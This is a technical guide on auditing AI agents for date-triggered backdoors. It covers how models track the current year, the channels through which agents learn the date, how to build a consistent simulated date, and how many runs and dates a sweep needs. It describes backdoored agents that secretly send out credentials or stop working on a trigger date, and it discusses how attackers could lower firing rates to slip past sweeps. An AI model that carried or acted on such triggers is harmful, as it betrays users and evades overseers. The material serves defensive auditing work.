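To test a direction, the researchers run the model on "In 1960, there" and on "In 2040, there". They copy the value along that direction from the second run into the first, changing nothing else. If the direction encodes the information the model uses to choose a tense, the sentence about 1960 should now continue with a present or future verb. A training procedure found directions that have this effect at the last token of the year, in layers 4 through 22 of the model's 32.

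Randomly chosen directions gave the expected tense in 14% of cases, which is the share of pairs where the tense should not have changed. A network with random weights scored zero. Copying the value from a number in a sum, such as the 1789 in "732 - 1 + 1789 is", worked more than 90% of the time in several early layers but only 35% by layer 20. The early layers apparently respond to any number that looks like a year, while the later ones respond mainly to actual dates.

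This direction in effect represents whether the model treats the year in the sentence as past. The experiment did not find a separate stored value for today's date that an auditor could read or reset.

To study the year the model states, the group instead set the output of one type of component to zero across five neighboring layers, at one token, and measured the effect on the first digits of the year. They used four phrasings, including "What is the current year?" and "Date today:", with ten variants of each. The parts of the network that mattered most were fairly stable within a phrasing but differed between phrasings. The largest effect often came from the first token of the prompt, even when that token had nothing to do with time, probably because models commonly direct a lot of attention to the first token whatever it is.

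The group concluded that the model has no consistent pathway for producing the year it states. They used only one technique on one fairly small model, so a common pathway could still exist. Auditors do not yet know where in the network to check which date a model is about to state.

### Changing the year with a system prompt

The most important experiment for a date sweep changed the year in the system prompt. The group gave versions of OLMo2-1B the line "The current year is [target year]" for every year from 1900 to 2250, and measured the stated year and the associative year each time. In the version fine-tuned with a system prompt that stated the year, the stated year matched the target in 94.6% of cases, with an average error of less than half a year, but the associative year matched in 1.7%.

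A version without that fine-tuning did worse on the stated year, matching 50.7% of the targets and missing by an average of almost seven years. A model apparently learns to use a date line partly by seeing date lines in training. The associative year matched in only 1.4% of cases, and in both versions it stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever the prompt contained.

These percentages come from a stricter test than an auditor needs. They count only exact matches, over target years spanning three and a half centuries, while most of the dates that matter for a deployed agent lie in the next few years. The associative year reached 2029 when that was the target, but it was 2024 when the target was 2041. A small step forward may therefore move both years even if a large one doesn't, though a result for one nearby year in a small model is weak evidence.

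The group repeated the prompting test on nine larger or more recent models:

| Model | Stated year matched | Associative year matched |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
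| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

The best result for the associative year was 53.3%, and model size was a poor predictor. Qwen 3.5 9B stated every target year correctly but matched the tense for almost none of them. The stated year can also be hard to change. Gemma 3 27B gave the right one for fewer than a third of the targets. Before relying on a date sweep, an auditor could at least ask the model for the year under each date. This would catch dates the model had not adopted, though a correct answer would not show that anything besides the stated year had changed.

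### Changing the year in the weights

The group also tried two ways of changing the model itself. One was the fine-tuning on shifted years described above. The other was weight editing, which calculates a small, targeted change to a few layers. They made one edit aimed at the stated year and a different one aimed at verb tense. Each cell below gives the stated year first and the associative year second, all for versions of OLMo2-1B:

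| Target | System prompt | Fine-tuning on shifted years | Edit for the stated year | Edit for tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

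Fine-tuning moved the associative year further than prompting did, but it reached the target year in only one of eight models and failed for distant years. The edit for tense brought the associative year to within six years of each of the eight targets but left the stated year at 2022 or 2023. The edit for the stated year moved that year but not the associative year, and no method reliably moved both.

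### The same gap in what a model knows

Researchers have found a similar gap when they instruct a model to ignore recent knowledge. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) told three models to answer as if their training data ended at an earlier date. The instruction worked about 82.5% of the time when a question asked directly about something that had changed since that date, such as who was president, but only 19.2% of the time when a later event merely influenced the answer. For example, a model given a 2018 cutoff should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will be held in 2020. If it answers 2021, it has used its knowledge of the pandemic, which delayed the Games.

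Models trained to reason at length did much better on these indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 70% of the time, compared with about 15% for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before answering. But prompting an ordinary model to reason can lower its success rate. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o succeeded 50.5% of the time by a strict measure on a filtered version of the same questions. Adding "Let's think step by step" lowered this to 25.1%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up the facts the model was supposed to ignore. Having the model first restate its pretended cutoff in a short sentence raised it to 64.6%.

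Asai and colleagues also asked Llama 3.3 70B whether 900 historical events had ever happened, while telling it to pretend that its knowledge stopped at a date up to nine years before each event. The model correctly answered no in 72% of cases, and in 89.5% when it first restated the cutoff and recalled some relevant facts from before that date. Without the instruction, the model could correctly date every event, so the remaining errors came from failing to set that knowledge aside.

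A future trigger is easier to test for than a past one in one respect, because a model pretending it is 2028 has no training data from after that date to ignore. But its training data also omits everything that happened between its cutoff and 2028, and that gap could be evidence against the new date. Some models dispute even a true date when it falls after their training data ends.

### Which triggers a new date should reach

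None of these experiments involved a backdoor, so any conclusions about triggers are inferences. If a trigger depends on the date the model reads or states, changing the date in the prompt should activate it, provided the model accepts the new date. The *SilentCall* agent has this kind of trigger, since its training examples tied the payload to the date in the system prompt.

A trigger tied to deeper associations might not respond to a changed date. But the associative year can't work as a countdown on its own, because it is fixed in the weights and doesn't advance with the calendar. A condition that depended only on it would stay true or stay false until someone retrained the model. For such a trigger to start working in 2028, something the model reads would have to change that year.

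By 2028, people will write about 2027 in the past tense, and an agent's files will be full of new products, prices and names. A model could have learned to respond to that kind of text instead of to a date line, just as one Llama 2 model learned to react to later news headlines. If an auditor then put "1 January 2028" above a folder of invoices from 2026, the agent would behave normally, and the auditor would learn little about what it does when the invoices come from 2028. It is unknown how often training produces triggers like this.

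### Elapsed time

Triggers that depend on elapsed time add another difficulty. As Garikaparthi (2026) points out in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, a model may know how long tasks take people and can read a timestamp, but it has no access to its own speed or to the time that passes while it writes. Before starting 68 tasks, GPT-5 typically overestimated how long they would take it by a factor of about six. Estimates made after the tasks were no more reliable. For example, GPT-4o estimated that tasks that had run for ten minutes took 30 seconds.

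More recent agents do much better, but they rely on written evidence. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three of them how long their own finished runs had taken. With the session intact, GPT-5.6 Sol was typically off by a factor of only 1.07. Removing timestamps and other time cues from the transcript, along with the agent's encrypted reasoning, raised that factor to 5.38. For Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, it reached about 2.6. Short quiz questions account for most of the error in the two GPT models. Without those questions, all three agents were off by a factor of two or less, so even a stripped transcript contains some information about time.

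A language model may judge how much time has passed partly from the length of the transcript. In an early version of the study, the number of visible events in a Claude Code session correlated with its running time at 0.91. Cheng and colleagues tested whether agents look up old information again. Across 18 models, agents called tools more often as conversations grew longer, with or without timestamps, as if they were using the number of messages to estimate elapsed time. Six Qwen models that wrote out their reasoning quoted a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases. A general reminder to consider elapsed time had little effect, but training on human judgments improved the results a great deal. If an auditor simulates three months with a handful of messages, the agent might therefore not act as if three months had passed.

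A model can also receive elapsed time without reading it as text. *ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) fed the number of elapsed seconds directly into the internal activations of a small Qwen model, which then had to choose actions such as refreshing stored data. The model chose correctly 93% of the time with the number and 55% without it. When the researchers shuffled the numbers between questions, the model followed the wrong times and accuracy fell to 33%. An ordinary timestamp in the prompt worked better, at 99%, so developers have little reason to prefer feeding time into the activations. If an agent did receive time this way, changing the dates in its text would not change the elapsed time fed into its activations.

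An agent may work out how much time has passed and still not act on it. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, a user books a medical check-up for 6 May, returns to the conversation on 5 June and asks how to spend the evening. The agents had the date, and in 342 of 346 responses they noted in their written reasoning that the appointment had passed. In 116 of those responses, they still told the user to prepare for it. Two models produced almost all of these errors, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced none. When the researchers placed a clock reading in the conversation, the share of answers that treated the appointment as upcoming rose from 18 of 93 after a one-month gap to 30 of 93 after a four-month gap.

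When the researchers stated today's date, the date of the appointment and the fact that it had passed, none of the 123 matched responses treated the appointment as upcoming, compared with 73 when the agent had to look up the date itself. For a trigger such as "90 days after the first invoice", this suggests testing the agent both with the two dates alone, as it would normally see them, and with an added sentence stating that more than 90 days have passed. If the payload appeared only with the added sentence, the agent would have the trigger but might fail to work out for itself when the condition is met.

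## Where an agent reads the date and what an auditor can change

An agent can learn the date from many places besides its system prompt. If an auditor changes only the date line there, the agent may read the real date somewhere else and act on it. These are the main channels:

| Channel | Who controls it | How an auditor can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Date line in the prompt | The harness | Edit the harness, or set the clock it reads |
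| Hidden platform message | The company that serves the model | Usually impossible without the model's weights |
| Clock command or tool | The machine that runs the agent's tools, or the harness | Set that machine's clock, or replace the tool's answer |
| File times and version history | The file system and the version-control program | Rebuild the files and history with new dates |
| Logs | The programs that write them | Rerun those programs under the new clock, or rewrite the logs |
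| Emails | The mail server, or the test's imitation of one | Rewrite the headers and any dates in the text |
| Web pages and search results | Outside websites and the search company | Block them, or replay saved copies |
| Software versions | Software publishers and whoever set up the machine | Fix the versions and supply a private download server |
| Memory from earlier sessions | The harness or a separate memory store | Edit the stored entries |

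### Dates from the harness

The harness alone can supply the date in several ways. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, reads the machine's clock whenever it builds the system prompt and adds a line with today's date. In February 2026, the code change *feat: add local date/timezone to turn environment context* made Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, put the local date and time zone into a block of text that describes the agent's surroundings. Codex also stores both with each turn, so an old session still contains its old dates when someone resumes it. In the example in *codex-protocol* (2026), the log file that holds this block also has a UTC timestamp, so an agent that opened the log would find a second date there.

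*Giving Codex CLI a Clock* (2026) describes two more channels, which in August 2026 were available only in test versions of Codex and were off by default. The harness can insert the current time into the conversation after every few requests to the model, and the agent can call a clock tool. A setting called the external clock makes Codex get the time from another program instead of the machine's clock. *Add app-server current-time impl (3/n)*, by OpenAI developer rka-oai (2026), shows that Codex requests the time in a particular conversation and the other program replies with the number of seconds since the start of 1970.

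An auditor could write that other program to return any date. Any helper agents the main agent starts inherit the setting, so they would get the same date. But the setting covers only the inserted reminders and the clock tool. The auditor would have to check the February date block separately, and the files would keep their real dates.

Old files can be consistent with a later date. *Giving Codex CLI a Clock* points out that a model seeing only old file times can't tell whether the project has been idle for six months or the conversation is taking place six months ago.

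### Dates the platform inserts

Most developers use commercial models through an API, which sends their requests to a model on the company's servers. The company can add text to each request that the developer never sees. Willison (2025) reported in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, dated 15 August 2025, that GPT-5 gave the correct date when asked through OpenAI's API without Willison supplying it. When Willison added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the same date in French.

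The inserted date changes for everyone at midnight UTC, as noted in *TO OPENAI*, a complaint on OpenAI's developer forum. A batch of tests that runs past midnight UTC would therefore include two different dates.

In February 2026, a developer reported in *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* that the inserted date had spoiled tests of a scheduling agent. The tests used search results from a fixed day, so the agent had to believe it was that day. The developer told four models to behave as though it were 6 February, when OpenAI's inserted date was 12 February. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini 3 models answered 6 February. GPT-5 mini answered 12 February and explained that the two instructions conflicted. The post gives only one answer per model, and the dates were only six days apart, so it doesn't show which date GPT-5.2 would accept if the developer's date were years ahead.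 Conflicting dates can also reveal to a model that it is in a simulation, as happened with GPT-5 mini in another test.

Attaching a tool can add another date to the model's context. In August 2026, *Hosted web_search tool injects a UTC "current date" into the model context* described a test of GPT-5.6 Luna at 10:39 pm on 13 August in Bogotá, when it was already 14 August in UTC. The system prompt gave the local date and time. The model answered 13 August without tools, but 14 August with OpenAI's own web search attached, even though it never ran a search. Attaching the tool lengthened the input from 61 to 4,497 tokens, and the model quoted a sentence from the added text that gave the UTC date. The developer tried seven workarounds, including stronger wording, a reminder after the user's message and the tool's own time-zone setting, but none worked.

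The hidden message can also give the model the wrong training cutoff. In dmarkin's *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, the model cited its system prompt when it reported a cutoff of June 2024, and it said it could not reliably state later facts. OpenAI's documentation gave the cutoff as 31 August 2025. If an auditor set the date to 2028, this error would add 14 months to the apparent gap between the model's training cutoff and the current date.

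OpenAI now documents the inserted date but doesn't appear to offer a way to change it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* advises developers to leave the current date out of their prompts because the model already has it in UTC, and to add a date only for special purposes, such as giving the user's local date or the date a policy takes effect. Up to 5 November 2026, OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists no setting that removes or replaces the inserted date. The closest addition, on 30 October, was an off-by-default feature that periodically reminds agents of the current time. The entry mentions no way to choose the time the reminders report.

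One reply in *Caching rate drop after switching to Responses API* suggests wording the developer's date so that it doesn't contradict OpenAI's, for example by calling it the user's true local date. That wording can explain a difference of a few hours but not one of 18 months. An auditor who has to use the API can at least replace the hosted search with a search tool that returns saved pages. If the model still gives the real date when asked, the runs mostly measure how it handles conflicting dates.

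### Building a consistent simulated date

When the auditor controls the other channels, the remaining problem is to make them agree. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the simulated moment. Noon UTC is convenient because almost every time zone then has the same date. Moving the date by a whole number of weeks also keeps every weekday the same.
2. Derive every other private time from it. Add the same offset to the dates of all commits, emails, logs and memory entries. Leave public history alone, because the model learned much of it in training.
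3. Move the clocks and the records together. Run the agent's tools in a virtual machine with its own clock, and turn off automatic time correction. Create the files after setting that clock, because the operating system records some file times directly from it.
4. Block outside sources or replay saved copies. A live web server usually sends the real date with each page. No public website has a security certificate that lasts 18 months, so if the clock is that far ahead, every live site will appear to have an expired one.
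5. Search the transcript for leftover real dates after each run, including the results of every command.

The harness may have to stay on a machine with the correct time, because its secure connection to the model's server also depends on a valid certificate. The auditor then has to replace any date the harness takes from that machine's clock. According to OpenAI, customers of its Agents API, which runs the Codex harness for them, can use OpenAI's machines or connect their own. An auditor who wants to set the clock would probably need to connect their own machine.

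Step 2 needs an exception for triggers that depend on elapsed time, such as 90 days after the first invoice. For these, the auditor has to change the current date without changing the date of the starting event.

A language model can do much of the searching in step 5, but a person should check the results. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) used models to look for information from after a chosen date. One model found such information in the search results for 14 of the 76 questions that used web search. Another model wrongly flagged a page about June weather that described the usual climate, not the weather in a particular year.

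### A coding task moved forward 18 months

Suppose an auditor wants to test a coding agent by having it fix a function that rounds prices incorrectly. The correct fix doesn't depend on the date. The real date is Tuesday 10 November 2026, and the auditor wants to move it forward by about 18 months. Adding 78 weeks, or 546 days, gives Tuesday 9 May 2028.

| Signal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Date line in the system prompt | Tuesday 10 November 2026 | Tuesday 9 May 2028 |
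| Clock command, in seconds since 1970 | 1794312000 | 1841486400 |
| Latest commit (saved change to the code) | Friday 6 November 2026 | Friday 5 May 2028 |
| Time on the edited file | Friday 6 November 2026 | Friday 5 May 2028 |
| Email reporting the bug | Monday 9 November 2026 | Monday 8 May 2028 |
| Log of the failing test | 10 November 2026, 09:12 UTC | 9 May 2028, 09:12 UTC |
| Memory of an earlier session | Monday 14 September 2026 | Monday 13 March 2028 |
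| Main software library | Version 4.2, released in October 2026 | The same version and release date |
| Web search | Live results | Saved pages, with invented ones for later months |
| Date inserted by the platform | 10 November 2026 | Still the real date through an API; absent with downloaded weights |

The version history takes the most care to change. Git, the usual version-control program, identifies each commit by a code calculated from its contents, including its dates and the code of the previous commit. Changing one date therefore changes the codes of that commit and every later one, and the auditor has to update any log or email that mentions the old codes.

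The library keeps its real release date because that date is public. The agent sees a project that still uses a version from 2026, which is fairly common in real projects. But if the bug report mentions "last week's outage" at a well-known company, adding 546 days to the email's date would move a public event to 2028, so someone has to read the text and rewrite sentences like that.

The auditor has to search the transcript for the real date in every format. A search for "2026" would find the library's release date, which is supposed to be there, but miss 1794312000, the Unix timestamp for noon UTC on 10 November 2026.

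### Moving the date into the past

An auditor might set the date back to test for a trigger whose period has already ended. For example, an auditor working in 2027 would have to do this to expose the *SilentCall* agent, which sends out credentials only when the system date is in 2026. The model's weights may then contain information about events after the simulated date.

Researchers who test forecasting have measured this problem, because they often ask models to predict events that have already happened. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to answer more than 470 forecasting questions using only knowledge from before 2023. Some of the events happened before the models' training data ended, and others happened after. The models would have predicted both groups equally well if the instruction had worked, but it closed only 48% of the gap.

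The later events might have been harder to predict, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions about events in the last three months of 2024. They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered those months, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. The two scored about the same on events after both models' training data ended, so DeepSeek's better score on the 2024 questions probably came from its training data.

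An audit of the models' written reasoning found no facts from after the cutoff in more than 98% of cases, yet the unexplained accuracy remained. Models trained to reason at length had a larger gap than the others. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, such models did much better on indirect questions, but that experiment counted an answer as a success if the model changed it after being told the cutoff. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a model can change its answer to a question about the Olympics and still make forecasts that are too accurate.

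Moving the date back only slightly may be especially hard. Asai and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 a plain instruction about its cutoff. When the cutoff was in the year of an event, the model correctly denied that the event had happened in 67.3% of cases, compared with 74.9% when the cutoff was nine years earlier.

Web search is a second source of information from after the date an agent is given. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 forecasting questions. For 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff. At least one page gave away the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. One page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. Other pages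 had old articles next to links to recent news.

These leaks were more common with older simulated dates, because websites had more time to update their pages. About 46% of the pages contained information from after the cutoff when it was in 2021 or 2022, compared with about 27% when it was in 2025.

The ranking of search results can also reveal later events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows a search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020. One result explains the Electoral College, which is relevant to that search only because of the attack on the US Capitol in 2021.

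Careful filtering helps keep later facts out of search results. In *OracleProto* (2026), a model checked 10,000 results that had passed a stricter filter and found later facts in 1.37% of them. Human reviewers confirmed all of these leaks and found none in a sample of 1,000 other results. El Lahib and colleagues recommend saved copies of web pages with known dates, but did not test this.

Training can reduce leakage from the model's own knowledge. In *TEMPO*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) measured how many of the claims two Qwen models used to support their predictions relied on facts from after the simulated date. With only an instruction about the date, 2 to 13% of claims did. Adding date-filtered search raised the rate from 8.1% to 18.2% for one model's salary predictions but lowered it from 11.9% to 3.7% for the other's. Training both models to avoid later facts reduced the rates to between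 0.6% and 3.7%. This training requires access to the weights and is a poor choice for an audit because it might also remove or alter the behavior the auditor is looking for.

A backdoor that responds to the date line may still activate when the model knows about events after that date. This knowledge matters more when the trigger depends on events, and it gives the model a reason to doubt the date.

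The auditor's own records are also harder to make consistent with a past date. If the project in the example were dated 2025, its code would use a library that came out in October 2026. The auditor would have to replace the library with an older version, and the bug might no longer occur.

### Moving the date into the future

A future date avoids the problem of leaked knowledge, but the auditor has to invent the new software, prices and officeholders of May 2028 or choose a task that doesn't need them. The price-rounding task needs hardly any invented details, while a research assistant that reads the news every morning would need 18 months of invented articles that agree with one another.

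Invented material about the future has to be consistent with facts that are already fixed or scheduled. The Los Angeles Olympics are due to open in July 2028, so an article dated 9 May 2028 should treat them as about two months away.

An agent can also learn from what pages leave out. El Lahib and colleagues describe a search on whether the US and Iran would go to war by 2024. It returned a timeline of conflict between the two countries that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war, which suggested the answer. A simulated future could have the reverse problem. An agent that is supposed to be in 2028 could infer that the date is false if every page it finds stops in November 2026. Blocking the web entirely avoids this and is realistic, since many real agents have no internet access.

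### Public interfaces and downloaded weights

An auditor with access to the weights has much more control over the date. The auditor can see every token the model receives and choose the date that the chat template inserts. The auditor can also read the model's probabilities, and so measure the year implied by its verb tenses as well as the year it states.

An API can hide or restrict all of this. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra doesn't return token probabilities or let developers adjust how randomly it picks its words. OpenAI also checks some agent runs for signs of misalignment and can stop a conversation for review. If that happened during a test, the auditor might see a run that ended early instead of the payload. OpenAI regularly updates the model behind the name "chat-latest", so an auditor comparing dates should use a fixed version to keep the model from changing between runs.

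Testing through the API has the advantage of including everything the company adds in real use. A backdoor could depend on the exact form of the platform's date line, and a test of the bare weights would miss it if the auditor wrote the date differently. With downloaded weights, the auditor can imitate the platform's message and change only the date. The hidden message that Willison quoted began with "Current date: 2025-08-15", though Willison couldn't confirm its full text.

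For models whose weights are not public, outside auditors may be unable to remove the inserted date. The developer could run the tests internally without that date or give auditors a version of the API that accepts a different one.

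## Testing the same tasks across many dates

Once the simulated dates agree with one another, the auditor has to decide which dates to try and how many runs to give each. These choices depend on how reliably a date trigger fires and how much of the calendar it covers. Researchers have measured both for at least two agents they built with date triggers.

### Two agents that respond to a date

In *Sleeper Cell*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built a coding agent from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small open model from Alibaba. Its trigger was the same as the *SilentCall* agent's, a system date in 2026. The test requests were routine programming jobs that each called for a terminal command, such as installing the packages a project needs. When the date was in 2026, the agent also ran a second, unrequested command that sent the machine's environment variables, settings that often include passwords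 and access keys, to an outside storage address.

The group repeated the tests at 21 settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. On average, the agent made the unrequested call in 99.6% of runs dated 2026, and the lowest rate at any temperature was 97.8%. In runs dated 2015 to 2025, the average was 0.7% and the peak was 2.2%. The unmodified Qwen model never made the call on those dates.

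No run used a date after 2026, so the behavior could continue indefinitely once triggered or stop at the end of that year. If it stops, an auditor who tested this agent only with dates in 2030 might not see it.

The second agent responds to a single day. PC Format's *Model AI może mieć ukryty „wyłącznik czasowy”* (2026), an article in a Polish computer magazine, describes an adapter for Qwen 3.5 2B made by "chkn little", who writes on the site Morgin.ai. When the date in the system prompt is 1 September 2026, the agent, which runs in OpenCode, stops answering questions and runs a command that creates the file PWNED-2026-09-01.txt. It did this in 9 of 10 tasks that it hadn't trained on, and on none of the comparison dates. The article appeared on 25 August, so anyone who tried the model that day with the real date would probably have seen an ordinary assistant.

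| | Agent in *Sleeper Cell* | Qwen adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | System date in 2026 | 1 September 2026 in OpenCode's prompt |
| Payload | Sends environment variables to an outsider | Creates a file |
| Still does the user's task | Usually | No |
| Firing rate | 99.6% | 9 of 10 tasks |
| Payload on other dates | 0.7% of runs | None |

Ten tasks are too few to estimate a firing rate precisely. With a true rate of only 56%, the adapter would still fire in nine or more tasks in about one of every 40 ten-task tests, so the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to almost 100%.

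Ordinary runs could have exposed the *Sleeper Cell* agent without any change of date, given the 0.7% rate in the first column. In a thousand runs before 2026, it would have made about seven unrequested uploads, and the chance of seeing none would have been below 0.1%. The invoice agent described earlier passes a thousand such runs because its trigger never misfires, but a trained trigger may be less exact. The runs would help less if all the misfires came from a few unusual tasks, and someone would have to check the commands to notice the uploads.

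### The procedure

A date sweep has six steps:

1. Fix the tasks, the tools, the harness, the model version and the sampling settings. Only the perceived date, and the records that have to agree with it, should differ between runs.
2. Choose the dates, including today's date as a baseline.
3. Run the agent $n$ times under each date, always from the user's first message, and shuffle the order of the runs.
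4. Count a concrete outcome in the harness's records, such as an unrequested upload.
5. Do the same with a trusted reference model, and subtract its change from the suspect model's change.
6. Repeat any date that stands out, using tasks that were not part of the sweep.

Shuffling matters most with a commercial API. If the auditor ran every 2027 date on Monday and every 2028 date on Tuesday, a change the company made to its service overnight would look like an effect of the year.

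The outcome in step 4 has to be based on the agent's actions. The *Sleeper Cell* agent openly described the upload in only 0.16% of its responses dated 2026, so an auditor who read its replies would almost never learn of it. Checking whether the agent finished its tasks would be no better. On dates before 2026, it handled an average of 87.7% of the test tasks correctly, against 44.7% for the unmodified model. But the harness records every tool call, including each upload. The Qwen adapter is easier to catch because it stops doing the user's task when triggered.

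The auditor won't know the payload in advance, so they have to count a class of actions, such as any connection to an address that the task doesn't mention, any reading of stored passwords, and any deletion outside the project folder. Counting every unnecessary command would be too broad, because agents often run commands they don't need. If this agent did so in 2% of its runs, the auditor would count about 146 runs in a sweep of 7,300.

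Step 3 requires fresh runs because replaying part of an old run measures something else. *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) discusses an incident that the AI company Cohere published in October 2026. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next was supposed to write a detection rule, but it tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud address, and Cohere's sandbox blocked the connection. The security company Check Point then had the model complete the recorded command 64 times, starting just before the address, and got 52 different destinations.

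That result counts against a fixed destination built into the model. But every replay started after the model had already begun the tool call, so we can't tell from the 64 runs how often the model would try an upload when given the task from the beginning. Wes concludes that the evidence supports an unsafe attempted action but doesn't prove a backdoor. An auditor who found one suspicious upload under a 2028 date and replayed only its last step under other dates would have the same problem, because the decision to upload would already be in the transcript.

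### How many runs each date needs

Let $q$ be the firing rate, the probability that the payload appears in a run when the trigger condition holds. Each run then misses the payload with probability $1-q$. If runs are independent, the probability of seeing it at least once in $n$ runs is:

$$P(\text{detect}) = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

At $q = 0.9$, one run misses 10% of the time and two runs both miss 1% of the time. To keep the chance of a miss at or below a chosen level $\beta$, the auditor needs:

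$$n \ge \frac{\ln \beta}{\ln(1-q)}$$

There is no general reason to expect $q$ to be as high as 0.9. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, reports that the payload appeared about 92% of the time in the largest of three backdoored command-line agents, and less often in smaller ones. Zeng, Severi and colleagues, in *Lazare, veni foras*, measured firing rates between 51% and 99.7% for triggers planted in two other models. The triggers in these studies were not necessarily dates, but the figures suggest how much the rate can vary.

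Some of the behavior described earlier was much less frequent, such as the shutdowns caused by the NuGet packages and GPT-4o's misaligned answers after the fish recipes. The table includes the rates of both, along with a hypothetical rate of 1%.

| Firing rate | Where it comes from | Runs for at most a 1% chance of a miss | Chance that two runs both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.6% | *Sleeper Cell* agent in 2026 | 1 | Under 0.01% |
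| 90% | Qwen adapter, from ten tasks | 2 | 1% |
| 51% | Lowest rate in Zeng and colleagues | 7 | 24% |
| 20% | NuGet packages, per query | 21 | 64% |
| 8.7% | GPT-4o after the fish recipes | 51 | 83% |
| 1% | Invented | 459 | 98% |

An attacker who expects a date sweep can lower the payload's firing rate, as whoever wrote the NuGet packages may have done. The payload then also fires less often in real use, but the attacker loses little if the agent handles thousands of invoices a day.

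The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, and repeated runs of one task may not be. At temperature zero, a model picks its most probable word every time, so two runs of the same task are nearly identical. A trigger may also work on some tasks and never on others. If the Qwen adapter always fires on nine of its ten tasks and never on the tenth, an auditor who picks one task at random and runs it twice misses the payload 10% of the time, while one who runs two different tasks can't miss it. If the budget allows only a couple of runs per date, each run should therefore use a different task.

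### How many dates a trigger needs

A threshold trigger takes the fewest tests to find, because a single test date far enough in the future will activate it. The auditor can then find the exact day by bisection, repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range and discarding the half that can't contain the threshold. Twelve more dates are enough to search ten years, which contain about 3,650 days, because $2^{12} = 4096$.

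Suppose the auditor searches the ten years from 10 November 2026 for the start of the invoice agent's payload, which is 1 January 2028. The payload appears on the last day of that range and on the middle date, 10 November 2031, so the threshold must lie in the first half. The auditor keeps testing the middle of the remaining range. The payload appears on 11 May 2029 and 9 February 2028, but not on 26 June, 18 October or 14 December 2027. It is present on 11 January 2028, absent on 28 December 2027, present on 4 January 2028, absent on 31 December 2027, and present on 2 and 1 January 2028. Counting from the middle date, the twelfth test leaves only one possible threshold.

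A single wrong reading can ruin this search, because each result permanently discards half of the remaining dates. In the example, the payload has to appear on eight of the thirteen dates, counting the last day of the range. With $q = 0.9$ and one run per date, it appears on all eight only 43% of the time. Misfires before the threshold can cause the opposite error. It is safer to run five tasks per date and treat the trigger as active if the payload appears in at least two. With $q = 0.9$ on dates after the threshold and a misfire rate of 0.7% before it, all thirteen readings are then correct more than 99% of the time, and the whole search takes 65 runs.

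A trigger that fires on only one day can't be found by narrowing down a larger range of dates. Unless it misfires on other days, a clean run on 31 August is no evidence about 1 September, so the auditor has to test every date, or about 3,650 dates over ten years. At $q = 0.9$, two runs per date reduce the chance of a miss to 1%, for a total of 7,300 runs. If each run took ten minutes, the sweep would take about 51 days on one machine, or a few hours on a few hundred.

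Other triggers lie between these two cases:

| Trigger | Dates to test over ten years | Runs at $q = 0.9$, two per date |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, detection only | 1 | 2 |
| One weekday, every week | 7 | 14 |
| One calendar year | 10 | 20 |
| One month, every year | 12 | 24 |
| One day of the month, every month | 31 | 62 |
| One particular month | 120 | 240 |
| One particular day | About 3,650 | About 7,300 |

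It makes sense to start with the patterns that take the fewest dates to find. The auditor could test one date in each of the next ten years, then one in each month of those years, spread over different weekdays and days of the month. Testing those 120 monthly dates would catch thresholds and most other conditions in the table that last a month or longer. It would also catch a one-year window like the one the *Sleeper Cell* agent may have, as long as the sweep included that year. If the trigger is a single random day in the ten years, the 120 dates have only a 3.3% chance of including it.

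An auditor is more likely to find the trigger date if they can guess how an attacker chooses dates. The Qwen adapter and the invoice agent both activate on the first of a month, so testing the first of every month would catch both. But an attacker who expected this would choose a different day, such as the 17th.

The auditor should also write each date exactly as the harness does, because testing every other format would multiply the number of runs.

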